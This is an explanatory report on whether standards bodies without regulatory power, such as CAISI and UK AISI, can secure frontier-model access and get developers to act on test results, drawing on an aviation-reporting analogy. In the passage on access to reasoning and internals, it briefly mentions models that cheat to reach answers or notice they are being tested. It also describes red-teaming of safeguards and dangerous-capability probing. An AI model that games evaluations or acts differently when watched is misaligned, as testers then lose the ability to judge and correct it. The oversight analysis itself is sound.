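# Can a standards body without regulatory powers get frontier AI developers to open their models and act on the results?

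## What is a non-regulatory standards body, and what would it need from AI developers?

A standards body works out how to measure and test things and publishes its methods so that others can use them. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a laboratory within the Department of Commerce, does this work. Since 2024 it has also tested frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, trained by a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar testing for the British government. Both rely on the companies' agreement because neither can order a developer to hand over a model, repair a fault or hold back a release. People disagree about whether this lack of authority is a weakness or the reason the companies cooperate at all.

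### What NIST may do

Congress founded NIST in 1901, and the section of the U.S. Code headed *Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024) sets out its current functions. NIST keeps the national standards of measurement, develops methods for testing materials, equipment and systems, advises government and industry on technical problems, and publishes data. It also helps industry and other bodies write voluntary standards, which the participants agree on by consensus. The section does not require private firms to submit products for testing or to follow what NIST publishes.

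The same section lets NIST sign contracts with companies, including cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), which cover joint work between a federal laboratory and a firm. NIST made one such agreement with the testing company Scale AI in February 2025. The agreement produced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes, as FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The government chose the subject, and Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They answered correctly about half the time, and the best model scored about 67%. Models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases. These findings are useful to know about a product, but developers don't have to act on them.

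Congress set explicit limits for NIST's work on cyber risks to critical infrastructure. NIST may not require anyone to use a particular product or solution, and no federal, state, tribal or local agency may use the information companies share for that work to regulate them. That bar does not extend to AI testing in general, though a bill drafted in 2026 would copy the idea.

### CAISI and UK AISI

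The Biden administration set up the U.S. AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023 (Investing News Network, *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave it a new mission to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, assess foreign models, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. A week earlier Lutnick had described a place where people could ask whether anyone had checked a model, adding, "we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards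 and Innovation*). By October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), following a presidential order that told agencies to drop the term "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". From here on, "CAISI", the name under which the centre signed its May 2026 agreements, refers to it in all three periods.

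The British government launched its institute in November 2023, around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, building it out of a taskforce formed earlier that year. It began as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. UK AISI is a testing and research institute inside a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, rather than a standards body in the strict sense. It has no founding statute and no regulatory powers. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that CAISI received $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, and had no permanent leader. The two institutes sometimes test models together, including the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026.

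### What a tester may want to see

A tester with the least access uses the public product as any customer would. This is enough to run a question set like DualChem and to measure how the product behaves with its filters in place, but it is a poor way to find out what the underlying model could do. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that ExploitBench, one of the tests of Kimi K3, measures whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a complete working attack. A model that refuses gets the same score on such a test as a model that lacks the skill.

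Access to a model before its public release (pre-deployment access) allows the same measurements while the developer can still change the model or postpone the launch. How much a tester learns depends on how long it has and whether it tests the version that customers eventually get. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, set up a separate, classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities at this stage. Participation is also voluntary, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says that the government asks participating developers for the model for up to 30 days before its first release to selected "trusted partners".

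A reduced-safeguard model is a version with refusals and filters weakened or removed. It lets a tester separate what the model can do from what it will do when asked. This matters because users find phrasings that get round safeguards, and a thief who copied the model could strip them out. Running the same test with safeguards on and then off also lets the tester estimate how much protection they add. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that developers may supply such versions under the agreements CAISI signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, which leaves the choice to the developers.

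A standards body would also need access to the model's reasoning and internals. Many models write out intermediate steps before answering, but companies often show customers only a summary. A tester with the full text can sometimes tell whether the model cheated to reach a correct answer or noticed that it was being tested. A record of the model's actions helps similarly when it works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies such evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of booking a flight, where older methods check only whether the booking is correct and so miss a serious mistake made along the way. The internals are the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and the activity they produce as the model runs. A tester with the weights can retrain the model on a few examples to see whether a hidden ability surfaces. The tester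 can also search the model for information that its written reasoning leaves out, though methods for this search are still immature. The weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets, so asking for them is a much larger request than asking for an early login.

The furthest step is to give the standards body access to models that only the company's own staff use, for research or programming. Testing them before any launch would show what the most capable systems can already do and how well the company contains them. An agreement to test models "before release" may not cover a model that the company has no plan to release.

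Consent matters less when a developer publishes a model's weights, as the Chinese company Z.ai did with GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI assessed that model. Anyone who downloads such a model can weaken its safeguards and study its internals without permission, although the developer's unreleased models remain inaccessible. A standards body can therefore do some of the deepest testing on foreign models without an agreement with their developers, but it has to negotiate to test closed American models this way, because their weights stay on the developers' servers.

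### Three senses of compliance

The claim that companies comply with voluntary testing can mean that they hand over the model, that they fix what the testers find, or that they delay or limit a release because of the findings. A company can give testers generous access and then change nothing. It can also fix a flaw or postpone a launch for its own reasons, so a repair or delay alone does not show that the testing had any influence. Showing influence requires knowing what the testers reported, what the company had planned beforehand, and what it did afterwards.

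The most often quoted figures measure how widely developers share their models. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware, May 2026) reported that all five major American frontier developers were taking part in voluntary testing before release, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. Those numbers would be the same if no developer had ever changed a model in response. Sharing a model takes staff time and carries some risk of a leak, whereas repairs take engineers away from other work, and a company that delays a launch can lose revenue and its lead over competitors. A developer's willingness to share a model is therefore weak evidence that it would delay a launch.

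### Four kinds of legal authority

Proposals to "give CAISI statutory authority" can mean very different things. The mildest is codification, which means passing a law that gives an existing body a permanent legal basis. CAISI has none of its own, so a new administration could close or remake it. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued for codifying CAISI at a hearing in January 2026, calling it "unhealthy" for every administration to start a new agency, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

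The *AI Security and Innovation Act*, a draft U.S. House bill dated 16 June 2026, shows how little codification need change for developers. It would place a Center for AI Security and Innovation in NIST and authorise $20 million a year for it, twice CAISI's present allocation. The center would test models under voluntary agreements, and its director would have no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". The center could not make a developer's information public without that developer's consent, and no government in the United States could use the information to regulate the developer's related activities. This restriction on use seems hard to reconcile with another of Obernolte's arguments, that CAISI's evaluations create a "regulatory toolbox" for the agencies that oversee particular industries. Whether the two conflict would depend largely on whether a test result counts as information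 that the developer provided.

A law could place duties on AI developers without mentioning the testing body. For example, it might require companies to publish a safety plan or report serious incidents, and leave enforcement to a court or prosecutor. But without some means of checking, the public would have only the company's own account of whether it had complied.

An access power lets a public body require a developer to supply a model or information for testing. NIST already has a roughly similar power over building failures. The U.S. *National Construction Safety Team Act* (2002) lets NIST send investigators after a building failure that killed many people or could have done so. They may enter the site, inspect records, and test and remove components. NIST's director may subpoena witnesses and evidence from anywhere in the country. If someone refuses, the Attorney General can ask a federal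 court to enforce the subpoena, and the court can punish anyone who defies its order for contempt.

In the same act, the U.S. Congress specified that NIST gained no authority to require anyone to adopt building standards, codes or practices. State and local governments decide that, and NIST still describes itself as a non-regulatory agency when explaining the law. So a non-regulatory body can still compel people to show it things. The parallel with AI is limited, because construction investigators examine wreckage after a disaster, whereas an AI tester wants an intact and commercially sensitive product before anyone has bought it. The act does require NIST to tell Congress each year how far others have carried out its investigators' recommendations. The House draft would require an annual report on AI, but without such an item.

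A stopping power lets a public body delay, restrict or withdraw a product. For example, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which the Associated Press contrasts with CAISI, can order a manufacturer to recall a defective car. It also crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and prescribes national safety standards. A body needs evidence to use a stopping power, and without an access power it would have to get much of that evidence from the company whose product is in question.

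### The two rival arguments

Those who favour a body without regulatory powers argue that a company will show an unfinished model, with its safeguards off, to a tester that cannot use what it sees to punish the company. Testers with this early access learn things that no outsider could learn from the finished product. The company has its own reasons to act on the findings, since it would rather hear of a dangerous flaw from the testers than from an attacker. A body that neither writes rules nor imposes fines can also earn a reputation for neutrality, which makes its measurements acceptable to rival firms, regulators and foreign governments.

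Critics answer that when access is voluntary, a company can shorten the testing period, withhold the version that matters most, or leave the agreement. It can also accept the findings and release the model unchanged, which commercial competition makes most tempting when the findings are most serious. A tester that depends on being invited back also has a reason to soften its criticism, which would undermine the neutrality that its lack of regulatory power is supposed to ensure.

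## What do the voluntary agreements promise, and how can they end?

Five American developers have signed testing agreements with CAISI, but none of the texts appears to be public. Outsiders know about the agreements mostly from NIST's press releases, officials' remarks and a Microsoft blog post. The British government has published its memoranda with three of the same companies, but they contain little about testing. Outsiders can therefore establish what the agreements allow more easily than what they require.

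### From two agreements to five

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic became the first developers to sign memoranda of understanding with the U.S. AI Safety Institute. A memorandum of understanding is a record of what two parties intend to do together, often without creating legal obligations. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda would give the institute access to "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also study how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as "non-legally binding", but NIST did not address that point in its announcement. NIST also did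 not define a major new model, so it is unclear whether the agreements cover the many smaller updates that developers release between big launches.

The Trump administration kept both partnerships but renegotiated them. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called them "ongoing" in May 2026 and said they "reflect updated MOUs". NIST said the new versions follow the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 strategy, but did not specify which terms had changed. The directives stress national security and American competitiveness, so the new versions may leave less room for other safety research, but that is a guess.

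Anthropic's agreement survived the company's dispute with another part of the same government. According to Tom's Hardware, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, after it refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, and two lawsuits remained unresolved in May. Either side could presumably have used the dispute as a reason to stop the testing, but neither did. This is only one case, but it suggests that testing can continue despite considerable political hostility.

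On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced three more agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Commerce Department later removed a notice about the agreements from its website.

### What NIST says the agreements cover

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can evaluate models before public release and keep assessing them afterwards. Developers "frequently" provide models with reduced safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, separately from the scheme under Executive Order 14409. Experts from other agencies may join the evaluations, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a CAISI-convened group focused on AI and national security.

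Most of this describes what the parties can do or usually do. "Frequently" describes what developers have done, but leaves open whether they had to. NIST mentioned no deadline for handing over a model, no minimum testing period, and no consequence for a developer that launches before testing is finished. The agreements may contain such terms, but NIST would probably have mentioned them in a press release meant to show progress. NIST did say it drafted the agreements to be flexible so they could keep up with advances in AI. Flexible terms are useful when the technology changes every few months, but they are also hard for a developer to break.

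NIST's broad aims for the agreements are to encourage "voluntary product improvements" and to help the government understand what AI models can do and how American developers compare with foreign ones. The government can achieve the second aim even if no developer changes anything, since officials still learn from the tests.

NIST's figure of more than 40 completed evaluations combines tests done before and after release, and NIST did not give the number of each. NIST published it on the day it announced the three new agreements, so the figure cannot measure the results of those agreements. Some of the tests involved state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased in May 2026. Those tests are better evidence of early access than the total, because nobody outside the companies could have tested those models without permission.

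Microsoft's blog post on its agreement, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, outlines plans to develop shared datasets and procedures and better methods for adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke a model into misbehaving. The company also expects joint work to test its frontier models and assess their safeguards. The post doesn't mention testing models before release or testing versions without safeguards, though Microsoft may have left these out. Without the texts of the agreements, outsiders can't tell whether all five developers have agreed to the same things.

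### What a NIST research agreement usually contains

NIST publishes its standard research agreement, the CRADA, which is a useful analogy for the developers' agreements, though their actual terms may differ from it on every point. CAISI's agreement with Scale AI is a CRADA, but Scale was building a test, whereas a frontier developer hands over a model. Officials have called the OpenAI and Anthropic deals MOUs, and NIST calls the three later ones just "agreements".

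The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 3710a* defines a CRADA as any agreement in which a federal laboratory contributes resources such as staff or equipment, but not money, and an outside party contributes its own resources to specified research. An MOU under which NIST provides testers and a company provides a model could arguably qualify. This matters because the same section forbids disclosing trade secrets and confidential business information that a company shares under a CRADA. If the developers' agreements are not CRADAs, this protection would have to come from the agreements themselves or from other laws.

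Under NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), the template for these contracts, the company discloses only what the research plan requires and marks it as confidential. NIST may use the information only for that plan. It needs the company's written consent to share it with anyone else, unless a law such as the Freedom of Information Act requires its release. This restriction seems to apply to sharing with other government agencies, so an agreement that lets TRAINS experts take part would probably need an extra clause. The template does preserve federal employees' rights to communicate with Congress and to report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to an inspector general, so a federal tester could still report an alarming finding.

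Both parties share the data they produce during the work and may use it for their own purposes, within the confidentiality rules. This would presumably include test results. Data that the company creates alone, at its own facilities and expense, can remain confidential. Each side keeps the inventions of its own staff, and the government gets a free licence to use them. The law also lets NIST withhold results for up to five years if they would have counted as confidential business information had they come from the company. (For a few subjects, including nuclear technology, the limit is 30 years.)

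NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* (2009), a guide for prospective partners, adds that the company may pay for some or all of NIST's work. NIST's announcements do not mention any payments from AI developers to CAISI. Such payments would raise questions about CAISI's independence.

A party that wants to publish must give the other 30 days to check the draft for confidential or patentable information. A developer cannot block a finding just because it is embarrassing, but it could argue that the finding reveals something confidential, such as an ability of an unreleased model. If the finding counts as confidential, NIST needs the developer's consent to publish it.

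The template does not require a company to change its product because of the results. It also forbids either party to use the other's name in advertising related to the agreement, or to imply that the other endorses its products.

### One evaluation, step by step

No public account seems to follow a CAISI evaluation from start to finish. NIST's announcements and the template indicate the likely sequence, though some of the details are guesswork.

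Suppose a developer plans to launch a new model in two months. CAISI can't inspect the company's plans, so it relies on the developer to tell it about the model. The developer could decline to give notice by treating the model as a minor update that falls outside the agreement, or it could delay notice until only a few days remain for testing.

The two sides then decide what to test. CAISI might want to know whether the model can help someone make a chemical weapon or break into a computer network. The developer could agree to the network test and ask to postpone the chemical weapon test. Under a CRADA, the research plan would record these decisions, and both parties would have to sign any later changes. A developer can narrow the evaluation a great deal at this stage without formally refusing anything.

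Next, the developer provides the model. It can let testers log in to a copy on its own servers, and it decides whether to switch off the safeguards or show the model's written reasoning. It might supply an early version and keep training it, so the testers would measure a weaker model than customers eventually get. For classified testing, the model has to run somewhere that can handle secret material, and the developer has to agree to the arrangements.

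CAISI then runs its tests, perhaps with experts from other agencies. As long as the model stays on its own servers, the developer can limit the number of requests, suspend access for repairs or end access altogether. It can also release the model before the testers finish, because CAISI doesn't control the release date.

Finally, CAISI sends the developer its findings. The developer can fix the problems, dispute them or do nothing, and it can ask for time to review anything CAISI wants to publish. After the model launches, CAISI can test the public version without special access, but it would need the developer's help to get a version without safeguards.

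In October 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported on work of this kind. Whittaker recounts in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that CAISI and UK AISI had red-teamed the companies' systems, meaning they attacked the safeguards to find weaknesses. UK AISI said the aims were to help governments understand AI's risks and to help developers improve their security. These reports confirm that testing and feedback take place, but they come from the participants, who had little reason to publicise any access that a company had refused.

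CAISI would know if a developer refused an evaluation outright. Late notice and a narrow test plan are much harder for outsiders to detect, because the evaluation still takes place and counts towards the published total.

### The British arrangements

Some of UK AISI's paperwork is public, including the memoranda that its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), signed with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025. Under their own terms, all three are voluntary and not legally binding.

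The voluntary agreements differ in how much they offer the testers. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), signed in February, the parties plan to continue research on capabilities and security risks through Anthropic's existing partnership with UK AISI. The memorandum does not mention access before release. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), published in July, is more tentative, since the collaboration "may include" expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with UK AISI, with a new programme for sharing technical information.

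Google DeepMind made the clearest commitment, in December. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which runs for 36 months, the company will give UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models. The memorandum doesn't define priority access, which could mean a month with a reduced-safeguard model before launch or a few days with the finished product. On the same day, Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, announced a memorandum between Google DeepMind and UK AISI focused on basic safety and security research. This may be a second document, since the DSIT memorandum covers far more than research.

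Testing is a small part of each of the three DSIT memoranda. The Google DeepMind one also covers a possible version of Gemini for government departments, early access to scientific tools for British researchers, and support for automated laboratories. It specifies that taking part will neither help nor harm the company in competing for government contracts. Even so, a ministry that wants all these things from a company risks losing them if the two fall out over testing.

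The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI also mention existing partnerships with UK AISI but do not give the terms of those partnerships. The British texts are public, but NIST's press release gives more detail about what testers receive.

### Who has signed and who has not

| Developer | CAISI | UK AISI or DSIT |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2024, later renegotiated | Memorandum, July 2025 |
| Anthropic | August 2024, later renegotiated | Memorandum, February 2025 |
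| Google DeepMind | May 2026 | Memorandum, December 2025 |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Research agreement, announced together with the CAISI one |
| xAI | May 2026 | None known |
| Meta | None known | None known |

Microsoft's British agreement covers methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and research into how conversational AI interacts with users in sensitive situations.

Meta is the most conspicuous absence. Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026 that every major American frontier lab was taking part, but its count of five left out Meta. *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June the White House was pressing Meta to join the government's voluntary reviews. In September Meta did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott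 and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments on safety practices. Signing it does not create a testing agreement with CAISI.

In its announcements of August 2024 and May 2026, NIST did not mention Amazon or Nvidia, which both train large models, or foreign developers such as Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China. Some of these companies may have unannounced agreements. CAISI has evaluated DeepSeek's openly published models anyway.

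### How an agreement can end

Under the CRADA template, either party can leave without giving a reason on 30 days' written notice. Either may leave immediately if they have a dispute that the signatories cannot settle. NIST may also end the agreement immediately if a foreign company or government takes control of its partner. Otherwise, the agreement expires on the date in its research plan unless the parties extend it.

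When a CRADA ends, NIST returns or destroys the material the company supplied, which for an AI developer could include a copy of a model. The rules on confidentiality, data and publication remain in force, so NIST would still have to protect the developer's secrets and could keep using the results it already had. Leaving would therefore cause the developer very little loss, but NIST would lose access to all of the developer's later models.

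The MOUs may be even easier to leave. If Jackson is right that the 2024 memoranda were not binding, and the renegotiated versions are similar, a developer might not even have to give CAISI 30 days' notice. Google DeepMind's memorandum with DSIT has no exit clause, but the company could leave early without one because the British government could not enforce the 36-month term.

An agreement can also end if a new administration closes CAISI or gives it other work. The 2024 agreements have outlasted one change of president, but only after renegotiation.

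A formal exit is probably the least likely way for access to fail, because it would attract attention and a developer that dislikes the testing can keep its agreement and offer less access. Access can also fail for a single model, as it did for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. While the American agreements remain unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer that cuts back access has broken a promise or done something its agreement allows.

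## Does having no power to punish make developers more open?

Developers lose little by leaving their testing agreements, yet most of the leading American companies have signed them. Supporters of the present system think companies open their models to CAISI and UK AISI because neither can punish them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* makes this argument for Britain and warns that turning UK AISI into a regulator would threaten its status as a "trusted, independent technical body". The think tank supports a narrow bill on frontier AI safety but wants someone other than UK AISI to do the regulating.

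### Why a developer might trust the testers

When a company lets a regulator test a model with its safeguards off, the results can become evidence against the company. If the model helps testers plan a chemical attack, a regulator with the right powers could block the launch or fine the company. CAISI and UK AISI don't have those powers, so the company doesn't need to prepare a legal defence before giving them access.

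A tester's lack of powers probably lowers the risk that someone will use its findings against the developer, but it can't remove that risk, because other parts of government may learn what the tester found. Experts from other agencies can join CAISI's evaluations, and UK AISI works with Britain's national security agencies, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also showed that a government can hurt a developer without an AI regulator.

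Companies also worry about their secrets. Early access can reveal a model's abilities, the weak points in its safeguards and its likely launch date, all of which would interest a competitor. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, says that UK AISI's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements and that many of them want more government intervention in AI. A developer might therefore trust them to keep its secrets but worry about the advice they give ministers.

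Skilled testers give a company another reason to cooperate, because they can find problems its own staff have missed. UK AISI has recruited from intelligence agencies, universities and AI developers. Its red team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, and the institute says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

Governments can also offer knowledge that companies can't get by hiring. Some of the facts needed to judge whether a model would help a weapons programme are classified, so a developer whose staff lack security clearance can't write a good test or tell whether an alarming answer is correct. Officials with clearance can do both. They may be unable to explain the result in full, but the company would know where to strengthen its safeguards even if they only warned it that a certain line of questioning produces dangerous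 answers.

Only one of these attractions, the freedom from penalties, depends on the tester having no powers. A regulator can also keep trade secrets, hire good engineers and use classified information. Firms voluntarily submit face recognition software to NIST for testing, which suggests that they see some value in a respected measurement. If developers work with UK AISI mainly for its skill, they might continue to do so after it gained powers.

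### What happened in aviation

The best historical evidence for the argument from trust comes from the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), through which American pilots and other aviation workers report dangerous incidents, including their own mistakes. It grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514, which hit a mountain in Virginia on 1 December 1974 after the crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning everyone else.

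The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes and enforces American aviation rules, started a reporting scheme in spring 1975. NASA describes even this first version as confidential and non-punitive. After six months the FAA had received no reports, according to *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. Linda Connell, a former director of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), recalled that the airline pilots' union had told the FAA that the agency could not receive the reports itself if it wanted the system to work.

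Pilots had reason to doubt the FAA's promises. From 1968 to 1971, the FAA collected reports of near misses between aircraft, at first granting immunity to those who reported. It withdrew the immunity after about a year, and so few people then reported that the scheme became useless (Eisenbraun, 1980, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*). Participants in the FAA's study of near misses also believed that the agency had manipulated or left out some of their data.

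The FAA therefore asked NASA, which researched aviation but did not police pilots, to collect and analyse the reports. They signed an agreement in August 1975, and NASA began work in April 1976. It received 1,464 reports in the first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an early review of the programme. The designers had expected 2,000 reports a year, but more than 5,000 arrived. About 70% of them concerned human error. A NASA official told Congress that people often described mistakes they wouldn't admit to anyone else.

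The annual total had reached 106,087 by 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and the system had received over 2.3 million reports by April 2026. Some of this growth must have causes other than trust, since people can now file online and organisations can send NASA copies of their internal reports. The jump in 1976 is better evidence about trust, although the immunity offered to reporters also improved when NASA arrived. Connell recalled that the FAA's deputy administrator, James Dow, had insisted on making it "really strong", so it's hard to say how much of the jump came from NASA's neutrality and how much from the stronger immunity.

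### How anonymity and immunity work

Suppose a pilot strays from an assigned altitude and reports it to NASA. The form has a separate strip with the pilot's name and contact details. NASA's analysts first check for crimes and accidents. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, with a copy to the FAA and the name still attached. For any other report, an analyst may phone the pilot for more details. NASA then stamps the strip with the time, returns it to the pilot without keeping a copy, and deletes anything else that could identify the people involved.

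Federal rules bar the FAA from using these reports, or information derived from them, to punish anyone, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

Immunity covers a different problem. The FAA might learn about the wrong altitude from a controller, without seeing the pilot's report. It can then investigate and formally find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if all these conditions hold:

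- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

The strip that NASA returns to a pilot is proof that the pilot filed a report. NASA can promise anonymity because it controls the records, but only the FAA can waive its own penalties. The FAA also pays for the system. Pilots therefore had to trust the FAA as well as NASA, and in 1979 the FAA tried to withdraw part of its promise to waive penalties.

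That March, the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would end the immunity but keep the reports anonymous. He told Congress that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, but that immunity had prevented another 116. He said one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule. Pilots' groups replied that such abuses were rare and that pilots would stop filing reports without immunity. Representative John Burton, who chaired the House subcommittee overseeing the FAA, found that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA had not asked NASA within 45 days whether a report existed.

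After a congressional hearing, the two sides compromised. A report would no longer protect everyone involved in an incident, only the person who filed it, and only if that person had no earlier violation. The system survived this change, so pilots evidently did not need complete protection. But NASA's good reputation could not have saved the waiver without the pilots' groups and Congress.

### How far the comparison goes

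The FAA has since shown that a regulator can get voluntary reports too. It takes part directly in other reporting schemes, usually alongside the company and a labour union. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* counts 262 operators running 767 such programmes. This weakens the claim that people will be open only with a body that can't punish them. The FAA's failure in 1975 seems to have resulted as much from its broken promises as from its powers.

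AI developers also differ from pilots in ways that make the ASRS model hard to copy. A pilot can stay anonymous among thousands of others, but CAISI has agreements with five companies, and a finding about an unreleased model would often identify its developer even with the company's name removed. Developers also hand over a product they hope to sell, while pilots describe something that has already happened.

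Immunity is useful only to someone who might otherwise face a penalty. Some pilots file ASRS reports because doing so could save their certificates. CAISI and UK AISI can't offer developers this incentive, because no regulator has arranged to waive penalties for those that cooperate with them. But AOPA reports that about 42% of ASRS reports have nothing to do with infractions, so many people must have other reasons for filing. A developer may likewise share a model because it wants the model's problems fixed.

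In November 2026 a committee of British MPs recommended an arrangement closer to the one in American aviation, in which a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, could delay or prohibit the release of a model. UK AISI would supply technical evidence, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The campaign group ControlAI would instead make UK AISI itself the regulator. If developers' trust is the concern, the aviation example supports the MPs' version, but separation alone wouldn't settle what the regulator may do with the testers' findings, which in aviation is governed by a specific rule.

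### A developer's calculation

Trust and pressure could each lead a company to share its model, as an invented example shows. Suppose testing is worth 2 to a developer because it catches faults early and improves the company's reputation, but the developer loses 20 if someone uses the findings against it. With a 5% risk of this, the expected loss is 1, so sharing leaves the developer 1 better off. With a 25% risk, the expected loss is 5, so sharing leaves it 3 worse off, and it refuses unless refusing would bring a larger loss. If refusing brings no loss, the two choices are equal at a risk of 10%.

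Now suppose the developer loses 10 if it refuses, perhaps because it is fined or the government stops buying its products. At a 25% risk, it would still rather not be tested, but it shares the model because losing 3 is better than losing 10. It would keep sharing until the risk reached 60%.

Advocates of trust want to make sharing less risky for the company, while advocates of pressure want to make refusing more damaging. An outsider who sees only that the company shared its model can't tell which of these happened.

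The developer might also share as little as possible. Suppose it can satisfy its obligations by offering testers the customer version, with safeguards on, for only a few days. This shallow test is worth 0.5 to the developer. Because testers find less, the risk of adverse use is a fifth of what it would be with full access.

| Situation | Full sharing | Minimal sharing | Refusal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
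| 5% risk with full access, refusal is free | +1 | +0.3 | 0 |
| 25% risk with full access, refusal is free | -3 | -0.5 | 0 |
| 25% risk with full access, refusal costs 10 | -3 | -0.5 | -10 |

A developer that faces little risk shares everything, because it wants the benefits of a thorough test. When the risk is high and refusing carries a penalty, a developer shares only the minimum to avoid the penalty, so the testers get a model but perhaps not the one they need.

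A law could narrow this gap by specifying which version the developer must supply, for how long and with which safeguards removed. But testers would still rely on the company's engineers to tell them that a more capable version exists, or that the model behaves strangely on a certain kind of task, and a law that gets engineers to volunteer this information would be much harder to write.

Aviation has a similar problem. Aerossurance's *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness* notes that Britain began requiring reports of certain incidents in 1976, and that European Union rules now do the same. A compulsory report can establish that an aircraft left its assigned altitude, but it may not reveal that the pilot was tired or had misunderstood the controller. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper promoting confidential reporting, argues that the best way to learn why people acted as they did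 is to ask them, and that they generally answer if they know the information won't lead to punishment. NASA is defending its own programme, but a pilot who fears punishment has an obvious reason to leave things out.

The example also shows why it matters who receives new powers. A law that let UK AISI both demand models and block their release would make it riskier for a developer to refuse access, but also riskier to grant it. The developer would have more reason to hand something over and to make sure the testers learned little from it.

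### The threat of regulation

The rival explanation is that companies cooperate because they fear what governments will do if they don't. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed a general version of this idea in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They argued that a regulator should start with persuasion and, if a firm keeps resisting, move on to warnings, fines and finally the loss of its licence. They drew these steps as a pyramid because they expected persuasion to settle most cases, which they thought it would do because firms know that harsher steps can follow.

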